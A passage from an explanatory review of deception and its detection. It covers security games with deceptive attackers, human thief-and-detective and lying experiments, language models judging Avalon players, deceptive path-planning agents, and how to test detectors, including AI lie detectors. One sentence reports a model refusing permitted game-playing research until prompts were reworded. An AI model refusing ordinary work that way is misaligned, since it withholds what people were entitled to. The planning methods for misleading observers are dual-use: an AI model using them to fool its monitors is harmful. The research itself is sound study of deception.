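If she knows that a fifth of the attacks are deceptive, she can at least limit the error. The honest attackers' λ is 1.99 if the deceiver made all 25 of his attacks on Y, and ln(63/37), or 0.53, if he made them all on X. The true value must lie in this range.

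Butler and colleagues estimate the range by working out what the deceiver would do. For each candidate value of the true λ, their program finds the false data that would benefit him most and calculates what the defender would learn from it. They prove that a higher true λ never leads to a lower learned one, so the true values that could have produced the defender's estimate form an interval. The program finds the ends of this interval by repeatedly halving the search range. Because small samples vary by chance, it repeats the search with ten sets of random numbers and keeps an interval wide enough to cover all the results.

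The defender then chooses the protection x that maximises

r · V(t) + the minimum, over all λ in the interval, of Σ q(i) · V(i)

V(i) is the defender's expected result from an attack on target i, t is the target that a perfectly rational attacker would choose, and r is the ratio of deceptive to honest attacks. The first term covers the deceiver, who has no reason to keep pretending once the defender has settled on her defence. The second covers the honest attackers. The defender assumes their λ is the worst one for her, which is the highest value in the interval if the attackers gain exactly what she loses. In the example she would plan for 1.99, which happens to be right.

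Butler and colleagues tested this in simulated games with 20 or 30 targets and enough guards to cover a fifth of them. The defender learned from 50 honest attacks against each of five earlier defence strategies. Each result was an average over more than 200 games. When the defender ignored the deception, her results worsened steeply as the share of deceptive attacks rose. With the new method, they worsened much more gradually, and the deceiver gained significantly less. Choosing the defence took under ten minutes even with 500 targets, but finding the interval was much slower and reached the 100-minute limit with far fewer targets.

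The method learns from experience but still needs an explicit model of the deceiver. The defender has to know the attackers' payoffs and what share of the attacks is deceptive. She also assumes that the deceiver expects her to take the data at face value, which puts both of them at level 2. A level-3 deceiver would expect the correction and might choose different false data, and the true λ could then lie outside her interval.

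Butler and colleagues also let the defender learn only once before she chooses her defence. In *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022), the attacker spreads misleading attacks over many rounds while the defender keeps updating her model. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) covers an attacker who is unsure what the defender will learn from his attacks. It also covers how he adapts once she starts to correct for deception.

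## How well do people and language models see through a deceiver?

Butler and colleagues had to assume how deeply their attacker reasons, and anyone who designs a recogniser for deceivers has to make a similar guess. Experiments with people can inform that guess if the deceivers are human, and can also show how people behave as observers.

### Planning a theft

Teo and colleagues ran two experiments to test their recursive simulation model, in which a snack thief weighs a short walk against the risk of accusation. In the first, 100 people drew paths on pictures of nine apartments by clicking from tile to tile. Each path had to take a flatmate to the fridge and back without passing through walls or using a tile twice. Half of the people only had to fetch a snack, while the other half had to steal one from a third flatmate. The researchers told the second group that the thief would drop crumbs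 somewhere on the way back and wanted to avoid leaving obvious evidence.

The thieves' return paths were 2.15 steps longer on average (95 per cent interval 1.36 to 2.95). Their paths to the fridge, when they had no food to drop, were about as long as everyone else's. So the thieves weren't drawing elaborate routes just because the task sounded devious, though that may explain some of the drawings that Jian and colleagues collected.

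The recursive model predicts the same pattern but exaggerates it. Its thieves walked 4.50 extra steps, more than twice as many as people did, even though Teo and colleagues had fitted the model to the participants' paths. It was still a better match for the places people visited than a uniform model, which gives every path the same probability.

The thieves often wandered around the kitchen, which can help them in two ways. A detour towards the other flatmate's room may leave a crumb that points to that flatmate, which is simulation. A detour in any direction lowers the chance that the crumb falls somewhere incriminating, which is closer to dissimulation. For example, if a crumb on any of the three tiles by the thief's own door would give the thief away, this happens 30 per cent of the time on a path of 10 tiles and 20 per cent of the time on a path of 15. The length of the paths doesn't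 show which effect the thieves intended. Either way, they had to consider how a detective would interpret the crumb, which puts them at level 2 in Teo and colleagues' numbering, along with the agent that feints on the two-goal grid.

A recogniser should therefore allow for level-2 deceivers even among people with no special training, but expect them to make smaller detours than the model does. However, the instructions supplied the motive and the warning about evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would think of this unprompted.

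### Judging from crumbs

In the second experiment, 100 people played detective. They first played six rounds as suspects to learn the task. Then they saw 27 pictures with crumbs on the kitchen floor and rated each on a slider from "definitely agent A" to "definitely agent B". Half knew only that one of the two flatmates had fetched a snack. The other half knew that one had stolen it and had tried not to leave incriminating evidence.

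The warned detectives were less certain, with answers 10.28 points closer to the midpoint (interval 7.13 to 13.57) on a scale that Teo and colleagues plot from −50 to 50. The recursive model predicts this, because a thief who tries to mislead leaves crumbs that are less informative. But a detective could also become less certain without working out what a thief would do.

In the grid, suppose the agent is on the left after 13 steps, so a naive observer gives A a probability of 0.9975. As we found earlier, a recursive observer gives A only 0.27 if she is sure the agent is a deceiver and knows it cares little about extra steps, so she favours B. Another observer hears only that agents may be deceptive, trusts her first impression less and lowers the probability of A to 0.73. These last two probabilities are both 0.23 away from 0.5. Teo and colleagues' test of certainty used only this distance,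 so its result would be the same for these two observers, although they favour different goals.

A better test is to compare models on the detectives' full answers, including which flatmate they favoured. Teo and colleagues compared the recursive model with several others, including the uniform model and a simple regression on four straight-line distances, from each flatmate to the fridge and to the crumbs. They also replaced the simulated paths with the ones people had drawn in the first experiment, then repeated this with the honest and deceptive paths swapped.

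The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. The AIC measures how badly the model fits and adds 2 points for each fitted parameter.

| Model of the detective | Not warned | Warned of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive simulation | 206.22 | 203.02 |
| Uniform paths | 200.85 | 203.24 |
| Distances only | 207.16 | 184.87 |
| Paths that people drew | 239.43 | 241.10 |
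| Paths that people drew, swapped | 247.85 | 245.34 |

For warned detectives, the distance rule scored 18 points better than the recursive model, even though it had five parameters and the recursive model only two. The recursive and uniform models scored almost the same, so giving the simulated thieves a motive hardly helped to explain what warned detectives said. The uniform model makes the same predictions whether or not the detective expects deception, so it can't explain why warned detectives were less certain. A distance rule can explain this drop if warned detectives give distance less weight.

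This doesn't rule out recursive reasoning. The models made similar predictions in these apartments, and the recursive model's predictions correlated with the warned detectives' answers almost as well as the distance rule's did (0.93 compared with 0.95). Teo and colleagues suggest moving the rooms and furniture so that distance is a less useful clue. They also suggest that people might reason more carefully if a wrong accusation had worse consequences.

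The poor results for real paths are a bit surprising, since a detective ought to do best by knowing how thieves walk. Teo and colleagues attribute these results to quirks in the drawings. For example, people avoided zigzags, so their paths covered fewer of the possible tiles. But the results also suggest that the detectives had a poor idea of what thieves do. The warned detectives' answers correlated 0.56 with predictions from the thieves' paths and 0.76 with predictions from the *honest* paths. These detectives may have read the crumbs as if an honest person had dropped them, and then been less sure of the answer. The evidence for this is weak, because the AIC slightly favours the thieves' paths.

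The experiment also can't show how often people catch a thief. Teo and colleagues chose the crumbs' positions to produce a wide range of predictions, and they didn't score the answers as right or wrong.

If observers do respond to a warning by becoming less sure, a deceiver gains nothing by going beyond level 2. A double bluff fools only an observer who infers the opposite of what she sees. An observer who is just less sure still leans towards the nearer goal, so the ordinary feint still works.

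### Lies that the listener might believe

Studies of spoken lies usually find that people detect them with 54 per cent accuracy, barely better than tossing a coin. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, point out that much of this research concerned surface cues such as facial expressions and pauses, which are weak and unreliable. They designed a game in which the receiver has to detect lies from their content.

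A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver knows the mix in the box but can't see the draw, and either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie. In one version, the sender gets a point for each red marble in an accepted report and the receiver gets a point for each blue one. If the receiver rejects a lie, the receiver gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If the receiver rejects a true report, both score as if it had been accepted, but the receiver also loses 5 points. In another version, the sender wants blue marbles and the receiver wants red ones.

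The first experiment had 212 participants after exclusions. Each played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles, against a computer that they believed was a person. Here are the results when senders wanted red marbles.

| Red marbles in the box | Average false report after drawing 5 red | Report that receivers were most likely to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 2.52 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 3.61 |
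| 80% | 6.33 | 4.59 |

A sender who thought that receivers accept and reject at random would tell the biggest possible lie every time. One who held back only out of conscience would exaggerate by the same amount whatever was in the box. The actual senders told bigger lies when the box made them more plausible. (The average of 4.80 is odd, since it is below the truth and senders gained nothing by under-reporting. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, so some of these may be mistakes.)

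Receivers also took the box into account, and they were warier of reports that suited the sender. When senders wanted blue marbles instead of red, the reports that receivers accepted most readily rose to 5.36, 6.64 and 7.05 red marbles. Oey and colleagues infer that receivers consider the sender's goals.

The scoring could produce some of this wariness by itself, however. Participants were trying to win by as many points as possible. Let k be the number of red marbles reported when the sender wants red. Accepting gives the receiver a lead of 10 − 2k. Rejecting gives a lead of 10 if the report is a lie and 5 − 2k if it is true. Rejecting is therefore better if the probability of a lie is above

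5 / (5 + 2k)

This is 0.56 for a report of 2 and 0.26 for a report of 7. A receiver who thought every report equally likely to be a lie should still reject high reports more often, because accepting them is worse for the receiver. So the receivers' behaviour is weaker evidence of reasoning about the other side than the senders' behaviour.

The second experiment, with 258 participants, gives stronger evidence about senders. The receiver now saw only part of the box, through a window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. The window might show mostly red marbles when most of the marbles in the box were blue. What the receiver could see explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the lies, while the contents of the whole box explained 0.3 per cent. Senders were fitting their lies to what the receiver would believe from looking through the window, even when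 they knew that belief was false.

Oey and colleagues conclude that both sides reason at level 2 or above, but their data do not establish an upper limit. They caution that switching roles every round may have encouraged participants to think about the other player, and that a pattern in the averages may not hold for each person.

These liars also differ from the agent that feints on the grid, because they expect some suspicion and limit their lies accordingly. A recogniser for human deceivers should be designed for at least this much sophistication, because one that detects only flagrant deception will miss a deceiver whose lies the observer finds plausible.

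### Deeper reasoning in simple contests

People seem to reason further when a game is simple and competitive. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) analysed data from an earlier experiment by Goodie and colleagues, in which people's choices were consistent with three levels of recursive reasoning. In these games, one player's gain was always the other's loss. Participants thought they were playing against a person. Some faced an opponent that didn't think ahead, some faced one that predicted their moves, and some faced one that reasoned one level further.

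Qu and colleagues fitted two models based on the I-POMDP, in which a player estimates how likely the opponent is to reason at each depth. They compared these with a model that only tracks the opponent's past moves, similar to the tally of feints on the grid. Against the most sophisticated opponent, the I-POMDP models predicted how well participants chose with about a tenth of the tracking model's squared error.

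Both I-POMDP models allow for slow learning. A player in these models updates the probability b of each opponent type m after an observation o by

b′(m) ∝ b(m) · P(o | m)^γ

An ordinary Bayesian has a γ of 1, but in the fuller of the two models, the estimates for the three groups of participants were between 0.05 and 0.22. Suppose two types start out equally likely and a move is ten times as probable for the first as for the second. After seeing that move, a Bayesian would consider the first type ten times as likely as the second, but a player with a γ of 0.22 would consider it only 1.7 times as likely. The participants could apparently reason about a sophisticated opponent, but they were slow to recognise that they were facing one.

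In a statement from the University of Georgia, Goodie said that people reason at these levels "fairly easily and automatically" if the game is simple and draws their attention to competition. In Qu and colleagues' numbering, an observer at level 3 expects a feint, and a double bluff would take a fourth level. The games in Goodie's study tested reasoning only up to level 3, so they can't show whether people would go further. They also left out a large part of the recogniser's problem, because the opponent had no hidden goal. The games were fixed-sum, so a player who knew her own payoffs also knew her opponent's.

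*Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examines matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. It is the guessing game on the grid without the extra steps. Many children and adults seemed to reason about the other player's thoughts, but the analysis often classified participants as only reacting to the previous round. This is a reason not to assume deep reasoning in every simple contest. An observer facing a deceiver that only reacts would do better to study its last few moves than to add another level to her model.

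A designer could reasonably treat level 2 as the main case for a human deceiver, while allowing some probability of simpler deceivers in any setting and of deeper ones where the contest is simple and open. On the grid, the observer needs only the share of agents that feint, because level-1 and level-3 agents behave alike.

### Language models as observers

Teo and colleagues also gave both of their tasks to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. As a suspect, it produced a valid path in only 28 per cent of its responses, and most of the others broke rules, for example by walking through walls. Its valid return paths were not longer when it was stealing than when it was fetching. As a detective, it gave a usable answer 47 per cent of the time, and those answers matched people's less well than the recursive model's did. Because GPT-4o is an old model, these results are weak evidence about current ones.

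In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) also tested an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 20 games of Avalon played by people. In Avalon, a Good majority tries to work out which players are secretly Evil. The model labelled each of 2,384 messages as true or deceptive. Giving it the earlier conversation raised its accuracy from 38 to 70 per cent, mostly because it labelled more messages true. Labelling every message true would have scored 82 per cent. On a measure that gives true and deceptive messages equal weight, the model scored 0.520 without the conversation and 0.525 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

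*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about recent models. Its version of Avalon has three Good players and two Evil ones, and only the Evil players know who is who. In each round, a team of two or three goes on a quest, and any Evil member can secretly make it fail. The players then discuss what happened. The model plays a Good player and has to name both Evil players from the other four, so a random guess is right one time in six.

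| Model | Games in which it named exactly the two Evil players, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

One in six is a low standard, because the failed quests rule out some pairs in most of the games. Across all 250 games, an observer choosing at random from the remaining pairs would be right about 32 per cent of the time, or about 8 games out of 25. All four models did better than that, so they probably got useful information from the discussion as well. With so few games, though, the differences between models with similar scores could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also had slightly different instructions, because it refused to continue in 16 of the games until Saad and colleagues reworded the phrases that asked for its reasoning.

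More evidence didn't seem to help these models. Together they were right in 32 of 40 attempts at games that ended after three rounds, but in only 20 of 40 at games that lasted five. One possible reason is that the prompt covered only the latest three rounds of quests and the model's own earlier notes. A wrong suspicion in the first round could influence the model's later notes even after the evidence from that round was no longer in the prompt.

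Saad and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on other games from the same collection. The best version solved 18 of the 25 games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, while the untrained model had solved 12 with the same prompt. The trained version solved only 7 of 20 games played by people, which had somewhat different rules and five suspects instead of four. The four larger models didn't play the human games, so we don't know whether their scores would fall too. Language models wrote all the dialogue in the original games, and Saad and colleagues accept that it may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of human deception.

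These results also don't show how many levels of reasoning an observer needs. The prompt asked each model to write down what the other players believed and, for its strongest suspects, what they wanted the observer to believe. Saad and colleagues don't report results for a prompt without these steps, so it is unclear whether the nested reasoning helped.

Language models can become suspicious of each other in less game-like settings too. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that each act for an employee exchange messages at work. In 60 of 82 runs, another model that read the agents' reasoning and private notes found that at least one agent had come to doubt a colleague's truthfulness. This count doesn't measure whether the agents suspected the right colleagues, which a good observer would also need to do. An agent that doubts honest colleagues has the same problem as the receiver in the ultimatum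 game that punishes honest partners.

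## How can one tell whether a defence against deception works?

A high score alone doesn't show whether a defence recognises deception or whether the deceivers in the test did exactly what its designers expected. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem when testing deceivers in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*. They had built two deceivers and needed an observer to judge them, but they had already used the only observer they knew of that allowed for deception to build a deceiver.

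### Two ways to hide a reward

Their agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. The reward function sets those rewards, so it serves as the agent's goal. The observer knows the possible reward functions but not which one the agent is pursuing. For each reward function r, the agent has already learned a value Qᵣ(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible.

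The ambiguity model keeps the observer uncertain. It measures how far a path o falls short of the best behaviour for r, then converts the shortfall into a probability:

Δᵣ(o) = Σ [Qᵣ(s, a) − the highest Qᵣ available in s], summed over the steps of the path

P(r | o) ∝ P(r) · exp(Δᵣ(o))

Here Δ is 0 for an optimal path and negative for a wasteful one. The agent rules out actions that take it further from its real reward. It then picks the remaining action that leaves these probabilities as even as possible. (The printed formula minimises the entropy, but the description requires maximising it.) The agent also ignores any bogus reward function that an action moves away from, since otherwise it would zigzag to keep every candidate plausible. On the two-goal grid, an agent heading for B climbs the middle column to (5,10), drops A from the calculation and turns right.

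The irrationality model turns the rationality measure into a way of deceiving. The agent is wasteful on purpose, so that its behaviour makes little sense for any goal:

IM(o) = 1 − the maximum, over all r, of Δᵣ(o)

It then takes the action with the highest value of

(1 − α) · Q′(s, a) + α · IM(o followed by a)

Q′ is the value of the action for the real reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The agent is honest when α is 0 and becomes more erratic as α rises. On the grid, it might step back down the middle column, which is wasteful for both A and B. IM has no upper limit, so the balance between the two terms depends on a rescaling that Liu and colleagues don't describe.

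### The computer tests

Liu and colleagues ran an honest agent and three deceivers on 40 path-planning maps with three or five goals, and on ten maps from a version of Pac-Man. After every tenth of each path, a naive recogniser estimated the probability of each goal. The simulation score is the probability of the most likely bogus goal minus that of the real goal, averaged along the path. It runs from −1, when the recogniser assigns all the probability to the real goal at every point, to 1, when it assigns all of it to a bogus goal.

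| Agent | Mean simulation score | Path cost |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | Lowest |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | Lower than either irrationality agent |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | Higher than the ambiguity agent |
| Irrationality, α = 0.5 | −0.009 | In some cases over four times the honest path |

(The statistics label the last agent 0.6, but the design and the path costs give 0.5.) All three deceivers scored significantly higher than the honest agent, though the difference was only just significant for the ambiguity agent (p = 0.04). None scored above 0 on average, as one would expect from agents that hide the truth, because perfect ambiguity scores exactly 0.

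The honest baseline depends on which shortest path the agent takes. On the two-goal grid, an agent that goes right along the bottom row and then up to B scores −0.91, while one that climbs the middle column first scores −0.25. The choice of honest route can therefore change the score by more than the 0.08 that separates the honest agent from the ambiguity agent.

The recogniser used to judge the agents also closely resembled one of them. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, Δ on the grid is the cost difference with its sign reversed, so the ambiguity agent calculates the same probabilities as the cost-based recogniser with β = 1. Liu and colleagues write that neither of their models contains an explicit model of the observer, but the ambiguity agent comes very close to having one.

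### Sixty-nine people who expected deception

In the second evaluation, Liu and colleagues replaced the recogniser with 69 people recruited online. They told the participants that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each participant saw 38 partial paths, cut off after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the journey, and estimated how likely each goal was.

People were less accurate than the naive recogniser, even about honest agents, and after a quarter of the path they did little better than chance. The deceivers still misled people at the 75 per cent mark, when the recogniser had begun to favour the real goal. The deceivers were more effective with five goals than with three. Lewis and Miller cited these results as evidence for using ambiguity against observers who aren't naive. The evidence is weak for the three-goal maps, where participants at 75 per cent judged the ambiguous agent slightly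 more accurately than the honest one. Liu and colleagues attributed that difference of under 3 per cent to noise.

Early in the journey, participants on average rated some bogus goal above the honest agent's real one. The naive recogniser never did this. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected the honest agent of simulation and looked for its goal elsewhere.

That may be right, but guessing would give the same result. Suppose a participant puts full confidence in one of three goals at random. The simulation score is −1 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.33. With five goals it averages 0.6. Unless Liu and colleagues averaged the answers for each path before scoring them, people who couldn't judge the distances would make every agent look deceptive. A comparison group that wasn't warned would have helped to distinguish suspicion from guessing.

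### The dilemma

Liu and colleagues list their naive recogniser as a limitation because it makes no allowance for deception, so it is less sophisticated than the agents it judged. The obvious replacement was Masters and Sardina's recogniser with the rationality measure. But the irrationality agent was based on the same measure, and Liu and colleagues wanted "a level of separation between the methods and the evaluation metrics".

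The irrationality agent tries to lower the rationality measure, and the recogniser flattens its probabilities when the measure falls. If flat probabilities had counted as successful deception, the agent would have tended to win by construction, as would the recogniser if a low measure had counted as detection. Either definition would largely have decided the result, and the test would not have shown how the agent would do against a different observer.

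Separation of method and metric requires scoring a deceiver or a defence with a different model from the one used to build it. This has become easier since 2021, because there are now other observers that allow for deception, such as Teo and colleagues' recursive detective. A test that meets this requirement can still be circular in other ways.

### A deceiver scored by its own recogniser

In Masters and Sardina's 2017 path-planning tests, the shortest fully deceptive paths scored 100 per cent. The same recogniser had guided the search for these paths and then scored them, so a lower score would have meant a mistake in the program. The paths were only 15 per cent longer than honest ones, which is more informative because the method did not guarantee it.

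A deceiver's score can change completely when it is measured with a different observer. For example, the cost-based recogniser cannot infer the goal from the walk up the middle column, but an observer who knows which agents usually take that route may be able to. A designer who tests a defence on the highest-scoring published deceiver may therefore have chosen a deceiver that is good only at misleading the recogniser used to score it.

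### A defence tested on the deceivers it expects

A designer who believes that deceivers feint might build an observer that always infers the opposite of what it sees. On the two-goal grid, this observer scores 100 per cent on agents that feint and 0 on honest ones. If the test contains only feints, the observer looks perfect, although it cannot tell deceivers from other agents.

The same fault is harder to spot in a more careful observer. The observer who expects a fifth of agents to feint by walking to (2,10) and turning back recognises this feint as soon as the agent takes one step back. A deceiver can mislead her by walking one step further, to (1,10), before it turns, which adds two steps to its path. Her model includes no deceiver that does this, so she concludes that the agent is honest and gives A a probability of 0.9997. She is then exactly as wrong as the naive observer, and stays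 so until the agent has crossed the middle column.

A test that draws its deceivers from the observer's own model is useful for checking that the observer makes correct inferences when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test those assumptions. Shinde and colleagues' simulated intruders, for example, followed the policies that the defender had assumed.

### Examples of deception made with a recogniser

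Records of real deceivers are scarce, so researchers have started to generate artificial ones. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues produce paths for testing recognisers and for training both software and security staff. They define three behaviours in relation to a risky goal, one the observer wants to prevent. An obfuscating agent keeps the risky goal about as probable as some safe one. A loitering agent moves aimlessly at about the radius of maximum probability, where the risky goal is within reach but not yet certain. A deceptive agent follows a "shoe-tying" algorithm, named after the detective who stops to tie a shoelace. It goes halfway to its real goal, then heads for a random place, and repeats this until it reaches the radius of maximum probability.

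The probabilities and the radius both come from the cost-based recogniser. A detector trained on these paths could learn to spot agents that hover near the radius or change course at the halfway point, and then do very well on more paths from the same generator, but human deceivers may not do either. Some of the paths labelled deceptive may also not be deceptive by the paper's own definition, because the random places are not on the observer's list of goals and she may still rate the real goal as the most likely during a detour.

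Masters and colleagues tested the behaviours on people. Thirty participants watched hospital robots, warehouse robots and chemical deliveries, and could flag an agent as suspicious and then stop it.

| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Mean actions between flag and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 0.7 |
| Directly to a risky goal | 91.7% | 81% | 2.5 |
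| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 8.2 |

Participants flagged agents that went directly to a risky goal at least as often as agents with any of the three designed behaviours, so the high percentages mostly reflect where the agents were going, not how they got there. But loitering kept people suspicious for longest before they acted, and deceptive and obfuscating agents got about three steps closer to the risky goal before anyone flagged them. These differences are better evidence that the paths resemble something people find suspicious, because no recogniser took part in the judging.

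### Knowing which cases are deceptive

On the grid, a tester knows which agents feinted because she programmed them. Nobody has an equally reliable list for language models, according to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Scoring a detector requires cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest, and labelling a reply as strategically deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and wants. A false reply may be a trained reflex, as in a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It may also be role play. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, wrote its lie as a scene from a story and described its own posture. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, so Gemini may be sincere when it is told that it is a different model and repeats this.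 Smith and colleagues consider looking for statements that the model believes to be false, instead of for deceptive intent. Examples would be easier to collect, but testers would still have to establish what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its detectors on replies that count as lies if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This gives a model that is only following instructions the same label as one with its own reason to mislead. *Did you lie?* (2026) addresses part of the problem by evaluating lie detectors on models trained to have verified beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic deception, but they don't claim that such detectors will fail.

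### Judges from outside the design

One way to separate method from metric is to bring in recognisers that played no part in building the deceiver. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, did this, and also defined deception without any recogniser at all. In their definition, an action is truthful if some lowest-cost plan from the current position to the real goal begins with it, and otherwise it is deceptive. Their deception score is

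(deceptive actions / all actions) / (extra cost / total cost)

A plan with no extra steps scores 0. On the two-goal grid, the feint through (2,10) has 21 steps, of which 3 are deceptive and 6 are extra, so it scores 0.5. The route through A has 25 steps, of which 5 are deceptive and 10 are extra, so it also scores 0.5. Every detour on an open grid gets this score, because each step away from the goal makes the plan two steps longer. Price and colleagues' results for grid navigation fit this pattern. Their averages over ten problems are all multiples of 0.05 between 0 and 0.5, as they would be if each plan scored either 0 or 0.5. The metric doesn't depend on any recogniser, but here it shows only whether a plan contains a detour. It also gives the middle column 0, because Price and colleagues count an ambiguous action as truthful.

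They therefore also used two recognisers. The first, mirroring, compares the observed behaviour with the best plan for each goal. The second adds landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point, such as holding the right key. The table gives the share of each plan during which the recogniser did not rank the real goal first.

| Domain | Mirroring, honest plan | Mirroring, bogus goal first | With landmarks, honest plan | With landmarks, bogus goal first |
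|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with keys and locks | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Lettered blocks | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Parcel logistics | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Honest plans are an important baseline because they show how often a recogniser fails without deception. On the grid, mirroring failed to put the real goal first for 72 per cent of an honest plan, so deception added only 20 percentage points to its failures. Deception added 52 points for the recogniser with landmarks. Somebody who saw only the deceptive plans would think that the two recognisers roughly agreed.

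The two recognisers are only partly independent tests of the deceptive plans. Neither is used to make the plans, and a result that holds for both doesn't depend on a single formula. But the second recogniser extends the first, Mor Vered co-wrote both recognisers and this paper, and some of the deceptive strategies also use landmarks. More importantly, both recognisers assume an efficient agent that isn't trying to mislead. A deceiver that exploits this assumption may mislead both and still fail against an observer that expects deception. A better test would use observers that make different mistakes, such as a cost-based recogniser, one that has learned from recorded journeys, and a recursive one.

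### People as deceivers and observers

The strength of the studies by Savas and colleagues is that they used human judges, who share no code with the deceiver. They built deceivers on different models and showed the resulting paths, along with an honest path, to the same kind of observer. However, the 320 participants in the first study judged only four different paths in total, all on one map. Adding participants makes the estimate for each path more precise, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold on another map.

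Human observers also have their own level of suspicion, which depends on the instructions they are given, and they may not try hard. Liu and colleagues note that their participants had little to gain from being right.

Human deceivers are more useful than human observers for testing a defence, because they can do things that its designers never thought of. Le and colleagues used 30 players in this way to test their gaze model. But such players are usually beginners, and few experiments let them study the defence and practise against it. A defence's success against them is therefore weak evidence that it would work against an opponent who has done both.

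### Outcomes in place of probabilities

The position paper *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) objects to measuring deception by how inaccurate the observer's recogniser becomes, because a false belief helps a military deceiver only if it makes the opponent act in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. The paper proposes a planner that works backwards, but reports no experiments. The planner first identifies what the opponent could do that would let the plan succeed, then which beliefs would lead the opponent to do it, and finally which uncertainties or biases could produce those beliefs. If an honest plan achieves the goal at lower cost, the planner will choose it.

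A defence can be judged in the same way, by its outcomes. On the grid, an observer who correctly allows for a fifth of agents feinting estimates the agent's goal better than a naive observer does. But if she must immediately choose one goal to guard, she still loses to every feint, so her outcomes are no better than the naive observer's.

But outcomes can also make a defence look better than it is. A guard who runs twice as fast will catch more deceivers without recognising any more of them, and an observer who closes both goals stops every deceiver along with every honest visitor. An outcome also depends on the payoffs and the deadline, so it may not carry over to another setting. It is best to record both the probabilities, which show whether the observer understood the agent, and the outcome, which shows whether that understanding made a difference.

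### Deceivers who adapt

Testers can also keep the defence fixed while a deceiver searches for a way round it. On the grid, an agent facing the observer that always inverts needs to try each route only once to find that going straight always works.

In this test, as in 2017, the deceiver optimises against its own judge, but the tester can draw a different conclusion. A deceiver's success against the recogniser it trained on is little evidence of how it would do elsewhere, but it does show that the defence failed. If the defence survives, the result is weaker, because a longer or cleverer search might have succeeded.

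The tester also has to decide what each side is allowed to learn. Cao and colleagues built their own neural-network observer because existing recognisers, including those that tolerate inefficient behaviour, don't adapt over repeated encounters with an opponent. They also let their deceivers see the network's probabilities. Both choices affect the result, so a report of the test has to state them.

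### A full table, with honest agents in it

Even with these remedies, each observer must be tested against each kind of agent. The table below shows the results for the two-goal grid, where each observer guesses the goal after 14 steps. The third observer is the one that expects a fifth of agents to feint and turn back at (2,10).

| Agent | Naive observer | Always inverts | Expects a turn at (2,10) |
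|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, takes a shortest path | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Honest, wants A, hesitates and takes one step back at (2,10) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wants B, feints and turns back at (2,10) | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Wants B, feints and turns back at (1,10) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The third observer would have had a perfect score if the test had used only efficient honest agents and the expected feint. The other two rows show that it raised a false alarm and missed a deceiver. Alon and colleagues' results for honest senders were similarly valuable because they showed that the anomaly test often led to honest partners being punished.

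A table like this covers only the agents somebody thought to include. An observer's average score also depends on how common each kind of agent is. The naive observer is right half the time if the four kinds are equally common, but almost always if deceivers are rare. Testers should therefore publish every row and point out the worst, rather than reporting only an average.

### A test protocol

Put together, these remedies suggest a procedure like this:

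1. Fix the defence before the test, including its goals, priors and thresholds. State what decision it has to support and by when.
2. Collect honest agents with varied habits, including some who hesitate, get lost or want something that is not on the list.
3. Get deceivers from several sources: planners built on other models of the observer, people with a real incentive to win, and people who have practised against the defence.
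4. Keep whole types of deceiver out of the design and training, not just individual paths. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* does the equivalent for lie detectors, which it trains on one type of lie and then tests on others.
5. Run a naive recogniser and a blind observer, who ignores the agent's behaviour, on the same cases.
6. Give a deceiver full knowledge of the frozen defence and a stated number of attempts, and record how the defence's accuracy falls as the attempts add up.

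The results should include false alarms, calibration and cost.

A test for false alarms needs a realistic share of honest agents. In Masters and colleagues' experiment with the robots and deliveries, four out of five agents were heading for a risky goal. Participants stopped about 79 per cent of these dangerous agents and 12.6 per cent of the safe ones, so 96 per cent of the agents they stopped were dangerous. If only one agent in a hundred were dangerous and people behaved the same way, 6 per cent of the stopped agents would be dangerous. A low false-alarm rate also takes many trials to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 honest journeys without a false alarm.

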